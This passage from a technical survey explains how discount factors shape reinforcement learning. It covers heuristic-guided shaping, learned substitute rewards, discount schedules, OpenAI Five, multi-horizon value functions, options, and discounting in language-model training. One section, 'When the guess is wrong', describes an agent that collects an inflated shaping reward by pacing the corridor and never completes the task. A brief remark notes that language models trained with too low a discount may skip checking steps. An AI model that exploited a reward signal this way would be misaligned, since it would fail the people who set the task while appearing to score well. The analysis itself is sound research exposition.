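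Cheng and colleagues say potential-based shaping did poorly because it changes the scale of the values, to which SAC is sensitive, and because it leaves the horizon long. The sign of the potential may also have mattered in the arm task. When the arm's tip is 0.1 units from the target, the heuristic is −11, so potential-based shaping at γ = 0.9 gives the arm a reward of 1.1 for staying still, which is more than the penalty of 1 per step. HuRL uses the same heuristic as a penalty at every step, and this penalty shrinks as the arm approaches the target.

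The comparison makes HuRL look somewhat better than it is, because the learning curves exclude the earlier training that produced the heuristic in four tasks. Cheng and colleagues also tuned λ separately for each task, after tuning SAC. In three of the five tasks, the best schedule kept λ nearly constant, so the agent never returned to the original objective.

A harder test used 16 video games from the Procgen collection, with PPO as the learner, the same settings for every game, and no imitation. Over 20 runs per game, HuRL improved on PPO in half the games and matched it in most of the others.

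#### Later work

*Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (2023) adapts the 2021 method to learning from a fixed data set. It uses the returns recorded in the data as the heuristic and changes both the reward and the discount factor of each stored step. In trajectories with higher returns, the discount factor is lower and the heuristic gets more weight, on the grounds that their returns are closer to the optimal value.

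Lowering the discount without such a heuristic remains a poor option for distant goals. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes this as infeasible for long tasks with sparse rewards, and notes that recent methods instead reduce the horizon relative to how often the agent makes decisions.

### Learning a substitute reward

HuRL needs a guess at long-term value before training starts. Reward tweaking, from Tessler and Mannor, instead learns a substitute reward from the agent's own experience. It keeps the training discount fixed at a low value and searches for a reward that makes an agent with this discount maximise the undiscounted total of the original reward.

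Tessler and Mannor prove that such a reward exists when episodes have a fixed maximum length. In their proof, they add the same kind of term as before, the optimal value of the next state multiplied by the difference between the two discounts. The substitute reward generally has to depend on the time as well as the state, because fewer rewards remain near the end of an episode.

They also give a simpler construction, which divides each reward by its discount weight. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the door's reward of 10 on step 60 becomes about 5,008, and the left reward on step 5 becomes 1.52. The discounted sum then equals the original total for every plan. This requires no guess about distant value, but it removes the benefit of a low discount, since the learner again has to estimate the full undiscounted total. No construction of this kind works at γ = 0, where two trajectories that share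 their first step always get the same score.

The method compares pairs of recorded trajectories. If one has a higher total reward than the other, the program adjusts the substitute reward so that the same trajectory also has the higher discounted sum of substitute rewards. The agent trains on the current version of the substitute reward while the program continues to improve it.

Tessler and Mannor calculated the substitute reward exactly for a small grid in which the agent has to reach the right-hand wall. Each step gives a reward of −1, or −0.5 in a puddle in the middle. Below γ ≈ 0.7, an agent trained on these original rewards stays in the puddle and gets a total of −11, while the best possible total is −6.5. At low discount factors, the substitute reward rose so clearly along the route that an agent considering only the next reward would reach the wall.

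They then tested the learned version on Hopper with the TD3 algorithm. The table shows average undiscounted scores over five runs, with standard deviations.

| γ | Original reward | Learned substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 ± 63 | 801 ± 510 |
| 0.95 | 523 ± 66 | 970 ± 253 |
| 0.97 | 678 ± 6 | 2,266 ± 730 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 ± 654 | 2,996 ± 617 |
| 0.985 | 2,656 ± 369 | 3,097 ± 454 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 ± 246 | 3,405 ± 141 |
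| 0.995 | 3,120 ± 106 | 3,161 ± 73 |
| 1 | 1,474 ± 608 | 1,331 ± 31 |

At γ = 0.99, the best setting for the original reward, the substitute raised the average from about 3,200 to 3,400. With five runs and this much variation, the difference could be due to chance. The gains at 0.97 and 0.98 are much larger and more convincing, but even with the substitute, no discount below 0.99 matched the original reward's score at 0.99. A designer who can raise the discount to 0.99 without trouble would therefore get most of the benefit without changing the reward. At γ = 1, where unstable learning is the problem, the substitute did not help.

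Reward tweaking needs no additional experience in the environment, but it takes considerably more computing time because each update compares many trajectories. To limit this, Tessler and Mannor compared sequences of at most 100 steps, although episodes could last 1,000, so the substitute reward had to extrapolate beyond that length. The method also depends on what the agent has already experienced. If no run in the corridor has ever reached the door, no comparison can show that the key is valuable.

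### When the guess is wrong

All these methods replace part of the agent's lookahead with an estimate of distant value from the designer or earlier data. If that estimate is wrong, the agent can learn to pursue the error. Potential-based shaping with the matching discount factor avoids this, because a wrong potential slows learning but leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Suppose a designer uses HuRL in the corridor with a task discount of 0.99 and a training discount of 0.9. The heuristic is 12 on every square while the agent holds the key, and 0 otherwise. This is somewhat too high, since the true value of holding the key is never more than 10. The agent receives an extra reward of 0.09 × 12 = 1.08 on every step with the key, for a discounted total of 10.8 if it continues forever. Opening the door brings 10 and ends the extra reward. The agent therefore fetches the key and paces the corridor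 without ever opening the door. It earns no task reward, whereas the agent without a heuristic earned 1.

Raising the training discount corrects this error, because the extra reward shrinks as the two discounts approach each other. Above γ = 0.94, the door is again worth opening. A schedule that raises λ during training would eventually pass this point, but a constant λ chosen for fast learning might not.

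Other methods use the task's own reward to check whether the designer's shaping reward helps. Bahrpeyma describes work by Hu and colleagues (2020), who observed that people often translate their knowledge into numerical rewards imperfectly. Their algorithms learn how much weight to give a supplied shaping reward by measuring its effect on the true return, so they can ignore a harmful one. However, they must solve a second optimisation problem in addition to the original one.

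*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) applies a similar check to rewards that designers write to make robot tasks easier to learn. The agent trains with the designer's reward but has to do better on the true objective than a policy trained on the designer's reward alone. The paper reports that this method outperformed PPO on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, and that it could reach expert-level performance with rewards written by non-experts, where PPO often failed.

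Testing a shaping reward by the return it produces does not prove that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Among the methods in Bahrpeyma's survey that add an adaptive shaping reward to the task's reward, none both selects the shaping reward by measured return and guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same.

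## Schedules, several discounts and longer steps

HuRL and similar methods depend on an estimate of long-term value. A designer without one can leave the rewards unchanged and apply the discount differently, by raising it during training, having the agent learn with several discounts at once, or making each decision cover a longer stretch of time.

### Raising the discount during training

François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN on Atari games with a discount that rose after every 250,000 steps:

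γ_new = 1 − 0.98·(1 − γ_old)

Each update to the discount factor lengthens the effective horizon by about 2%. The discount factor reached 0.99 after 80 updates, or 20 million training steps, so it must have started near 0.95. The horizon therefore grew from about 20 steps to 100.

The argument for a schedule is that deep learning is unstable at high discount factors. A network's early estimates are mostly wrong, but with a low discount factor these errors fade within a few steps, so the network can learn about nearby rewards first. François-Lavet and colleagues also point to children, who become much better at waiting for a larger reward between the ages of three and five.

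They compared the schedule with a constant γ = 0.99 on five games, with five runs per setting. After 20 million steps, the average score was higher with the schedule in Q*bert (13,031 against 7,960), Enduro (996 against 846) and Beam Rider (9,741 against 8,699), and almost the same in Breakout. The Seaquest average was also higher (6,095 against 4,072), but only two of the five runs with the schedule scored above 11,000. The other three scored about 2,575, which is lower than any run with the constant discount.

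The advantage shrank with longer training. After 50 million steps, the schedule alone was ahead in three of six games and slightly behind in the other three. François-Lavet and colleagues then doubled the initial learning rate and lowered it by 2% whenever γ rose. This combination scored higher in all six games, with 16,124 against 6,150 in Seaquest. They did not try the falling learning rate with a constant discount, so the gain may have come mostly from the learning rate. When they let γ keep rising past 0.99, the network greatly overestimated its values and the scores dropped sharply.

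### When early training never reaches the subgoal

In the corridor, this schedule would raise γ past the threshold of 0.959 after 11 of its 80 updates. Going to the door is then the better plan, but the learner can discover this only if it has experience of the door. If no attempt has ended there, the learner's estimates don't include the door's reward, so raising γ can't give that reward more weight.

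Whether the agent has that experience depends on how it explores. An agent that moves at random reaches the door in about one attempt in 13, so a learner that starts this way and keeps its data can learn from those successful attempts once γ is high enough. But if the agent has already settled on going left and makes a random move only one time in ten, it steps right 5% of the time, and its chance of reaching even the key before the left reward is less than one in 10²⁵. No schedule for γ will help then, and the designer has to make the agent explore more.

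François-Lavet and colleagues warn that a lower discount reduces exploration and can trap the agent in a local optimum, where it never discovers parts of the game. The three poor Seaquest runs may be examples of this. In one Seaquest run that got stuck this way, they added a rule that increased random exploration until the agent escaped.

### OpenAI Five

The best-known agent trained with a lengthening horizon is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. It chose an action every 0.133 seconds, so a typical 45-minute game took about 20,000 steps (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

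In a commonly quoted account, γ rises from 0.998 to 0.9997, but the 2019 papers give other values. Berner and colleagues used an agent trained at 0.9993 for their experiment on horizons, while *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. The table converts all four values into game time.

| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | Weight of a reward 20,000 steps ahead |
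|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.9993 | 3.2 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 0.0000008 |
| 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.0025 |
| 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 0.042 |

Berner and colleagues took the trained agent, with a horizon of about three minutes, and continued its training with several longer horizons. The longer the horizon, the more often the new agent beat the old one, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. The gains became smaller towards the end of this range.

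This is good evidence that a skilled agent can benefit from a longer horizon. It doesn't show that the horizon has to start short, because the researchers didn't train any agent from scratch with a long one. They expected long-range planning to appear only in agents that already played well. The last part of the increase may also matter little. A second agent, trained from scratch on the final version of the game, won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five before its own horizon reached the final setting.

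OpenAI Five also provides little evidence about subgoals that bring no reward. At the start of a full game, a win at the end is discounted to 4% of its value, even at γ = 0.99984. The agent received shaping rewards throughout the game for events such as gathering resources, and Berner and colleagues describe these rewards as important for successful training.

### One value function for each discount

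A learner can also use several discounts at once, because one stream of experience can update any number of value functions, each with its own γ. The agent acts on a weighted average of these functions.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) uses value functions with several discount factors to approximate hyperbolic discounting. As Moghimi and colleagues explain, many other discount functions are weighted averages of constant-γ ones. The hyperbolic weight 1/(1+t) is the simplest case, the plain average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of a few constant-γ value functions, with fixed weights, can therefore approximate a hyperbolic one.

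In the corridor, the left reward is worth 0.64 more than the door at γ = 0.9, while the door is worth 4.57 more at γ = 0.99. A weighted average of the values under the two discounts is higher for the door when γ = 0.99 has more than about 12% of the weight.

Under full hyperbolic discounting, the agent still goes left, because the left reward is worth 1/5 and the door 10/60. If both rewards were two steps further away, they would be worth 1/7 and 10/62, and the door would be better. An agent that had to wait two steps before setting off would therefore plan to go to the door, but turn left after the wait.

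Moghimi and colleagues call the 2019 method theoretically incoherent because its policy restarts discounting at every step, so it need not be optimal for any fixed objective. Their correction keeps the weights rewards had at the start of the episode. After t steps, the value function with discount γᵢ gets a weight proportional to wᵢγᵢᵗ, where wᵢ is its initial weight. If γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 start with half the weight each, the higher discount has 87% of it after 20 steps. With this correction, the waiting agent in the corridor would keep to its plan and go to the door.

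They tested the correction on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game and 40 million frames of training. The corrected agent beat the uncorrected one in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It still did considerably better than an uncorrected agent that could observe the time, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the gain. The comparison is between two hyperbolic agents, so it doesn't show that either is better than a well-chosen constant discount.

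TD(Δ), a method from Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), splits a single long-horizon value into parts. Samiei and colleagues describe the parts as covering different timescales and say the purpose is to speed up learning. In the corridor, the value of going right at γ = 0.99 would be split into 0.02, which is its value at γ = 0.9, and a remainder of 5.51. Nearly all the information about the door is in the remainder. The split can help more when rewards arrive throughout an episode, because the short-horizon part then contains more of the value.

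### Choosing the discount automatically

The best discount can depend on details that a designer doesn't know in advance. Samiei and colleagues placed two clusters of 20 rewards on a grid and varied how widely the rewards were scattered. The best effective horizon was 16 steps for the tighter clusters and 32 for the looser ones. Longer horizons also did better when there were fewer rewards.

A bandit algorithm can automate the choice of discount. It repeatedly picks from a set of options, favouring those that have scored best so far and occasionally trying the others. Agent57 (2020), an agent for Atari games, chose its discount this way. If the bandit scores each option by undiscounted return, a low γ does not shrink the door's reward in the comparison. In the corridor, a trained agent with γ = 0.99 would score 10 and one with γ = 0.9 would score 1. Until the agent with γ = 0.99 has learned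 the route, though, it scores no better than the other and may score worse, so a bandit that stops trying it too early would settle on γ = 0.9.

Samiei and colleagues let the weights depend on the state. Their learner keeps a separate table of action values for each discount. A small network looks at the current state and assigns weights that add up to 1, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted value. To train the network, they use the error in the undiscounted Bellman equation:

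δ = r + Q_mix(next state) − Q_mix(current state and action)

Here Q_mix is the weighted average, and its value at the next state is averaged over the actions the agent might take there. Every 50 steps, the network adjusts its weights to reduce δ² on stored experience. Each table continues to learn with its own discount.

In the main test, the agent spent 4,000 episodes on each of the three grid tasks in turn: the scattered rewards, the goal among lava cells and the four rooms. Across 10 runs, the return per episode stayed between 36 and 40 out of about 40, comparable to the return with the best single discount for each task. In the four rooms, the agent learned to reach the large time-limited reward in every run, but it collected the small ones less consistently.

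The weights were less reliable. In the second task, they favoured discounts that had worked well on their own in all but two runs. In the third, they did so in only four runs and favoured poor discounts in five (the paper's count leaves out the tenth). Good returns with badly chosen discounts suggest that the mixture does something other than find the right horizon.

Samiei and colleagues prove that the network will pick the best discount, on the assumption that the value function for that discount also has the smallest undiscounted error. But a fully trained value function with γ = 1 has an expected error of zero by definition. If γ = 1 is in the set, the assumption can therefore hold only when γ = 1 is the best choice, and in their own tests of single discounts, γ = 1 was often a poor choice.

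The method also relies on manual choices, although it aims to avoid manual tuning. Its designers reset exploration at each change of task and chose a separate learning rate for each task. They leave a comparison with other adaptive methods to future work.

### Actions that last many steps

The corridor's door is 60 steps away because the agent makes a new decision on every square. If it could choose "walk ten squares to the right" as a single action, it would need only six decisions. Such an action is called an option. It consists of a rule for where the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. How options affect the discounting of a distant subgoal depends on how the designer counts time.

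In the standard treatment, γ still applies to every small step. An option that lasts k steps then has the value

(discounted reward collected on the way) + γᵏ·V(state where it ends)

The door's reward still arrives on step 60, so at γ = 0.9 its discounted value at the start remains 0.020, and a perfect learner still turns left.

Options do make learning easier in this case. The door's value has to pass back through six decisions instead of 60, and the action gap is wider. With the left reward removed and γ = 0.9, the gap at the key is 0.031 for single steps, where a wrong choice wastes two steps, and 0.144 for ten-square options, where it wastes 20. Options also improve exploration. With the left reward in place, an agent that picks ten-square options at random reaches the door in one attempt in seven, up from one in 13.

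Alternatively, the designer can apply γ once per decision. The left reward then comes on the first decision and the door reward on the sixth, so at γ = 0.9 they are worth 1 and 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9. The agent now goes to the door, as it would at any γ above 0.63. This works because it changes the objective. A discount of 0.9 for every ten steps is about 0.99 per step, so the agent has a longer horizon.

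When options differ in length, discounting per decision can make the agent prefer a slower route. Suppose one option covers the whole 60-step route through the key, while a safe shortcut to the same reward takes 20 steps, split into two options of ten. The long route is worth 10 because it takes one decision, and the shortcut is worth 9 because it takes two. The agent therefore chooses the route that takes three times as long. The discount on a route depends on how the designer divides the task into options.

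Both ways of counting require someone to supply the options. Walking in a straight line is easy to specify, but a robot may need an option such as "fetch the key", and a designer who writes that option has already identified the subgoal. If the agent has to learn the option itself, that learning needs its own reward and discount.

### Language models

In reinforcement learning for language models, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the episode ends when the response does. On mathematics problems, a program usually checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. With γ = 1, the expected return then equals the probability of a correct answer.

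Recent work treats γ = 1 as the normal case for this kind of training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses undiscounted GRPO as the baseline that its method has to match. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) describes GRPO as widely used for training models that act as agents. These papers are not a survey of practice, but there is also a numerical reason to prefer γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer that ends after 500 tokens would be worth less than 0.7% of its full reward.

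#### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Ayoub and colleagues lower γ to shorten chains of reasoning, which cost time and memory. For tasks with a limited length and a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end, they prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy maximizes the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, has the shortest successful responses on average.

The reason is visible in the return for γ near 1. If p is the probability of success and L the average length of a successful response, the discounted return is approximately

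p · [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

As γ approaches 1, the second part of the bracket becomes so small that any difference in p outweighs it, so length matters only when comparing policies with equal p.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. Suppose a model can answer in 400 tokens with 90% accuracy or in 200 tokens with 85%. Discounting favours the shorter, less accurate answer whenever γ²⁰⁰ is below 0.85/0.9, or γ is below about 0.9997. The same bias towards earlier rewards sends an agent into the corridor's collapsing side passage. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a safe threshold below 1 exists for any finite set of policies and give a bound on it. But the bound depends on the number of possible token sequences, so for a real model it is practically 1.

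They therefore chose γ by trial, lowering it until training accuracy started to fall. They discounted only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of reasoning tokens. When they discounted by the length of the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also kept each update small, since a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason.

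The table gives accuracy and average response length in tokens, without and with discounting.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Length, γ = 1 | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
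| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

Averaged over three training runs, responses on GSM8K and MATH became 13% to 22% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. The larger gain on AIME 2025 is weak evidence of better reasoning, because that test has only 30 problems. In a separate series of experiments with a smaller model, lower discount factors kept shortening responses but sometimes reduced accuracy.

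These results suggest that the undiscounted models were producing unnecessary tokens, but they don't show that a low γ is safe when every step is necessary. Checking an intermediate result is a subgoal with no reward of its own, so a model trained with too low a γ may learn to skip it.

Ayoub and colleagues also regard a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting, but the two differ for wrong answers. Under discounting, a wrong answer earns zero reward regardless of length, while a penalty per token makes a long wrong answer worse than a short one. The penalty would therefore give a model that rarely solves hard problems more reason to give up on them early.

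#### Too little and too much exploration

Hua and colleagues use γ to control how long an agent gathers information before it acts. Their agents carry out household tasks in a text game, shop online, and operate phones and computers. On top of the reward for completing a task, the agent receives an exploratory reward equal to the larger of two estimates:

- how useful its present memory is for completing the task from this state;
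- γ² times how useful that memory would be with the newly seen state added.

The factor is γ² because exploring takes one step to see something new and another to use it. Exploration therefore raises the reward only if it multiplies the estimated usefulness by more than 1/γ². This threshold is 4 at γ = 0.5 and 1.23 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1, any improvement is enough.

Hua and colleagues trained agents with discounts from 0.5 to 1 and recorded the average number of steps per task.

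| Environment | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 12.4 | 17.3 | 22.5 | 31.8 | 43.9 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10.1 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 38.7 |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 13.2 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 30.9 | 44.8 |
| OSWorld (computer) | 11.8 | 18.3 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 42.6 |

When γ was low, the exploratory reward had little effect and the agents behaved much as they would under ordinary GRPO. When γ was near 1, they took about twice as many steps as at 0.9, and the redundant information they collected interfered with their decisions. Hua and colleagues chose 0.9 as a compromise between success and speed.

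The excess at γ = 1 arises partly because this reward is given for useful information and only discounting penalizes extra time. Discounts near 1 worked well when gathering information was penalized, as in Cooper and Velasquez's experiments. The discount of 0.9 also applies per action, such as a tap on the screen, rather than per token. If an action takes 100 tokens to write, 0.9 per action corresponds to about 0.999 per token.
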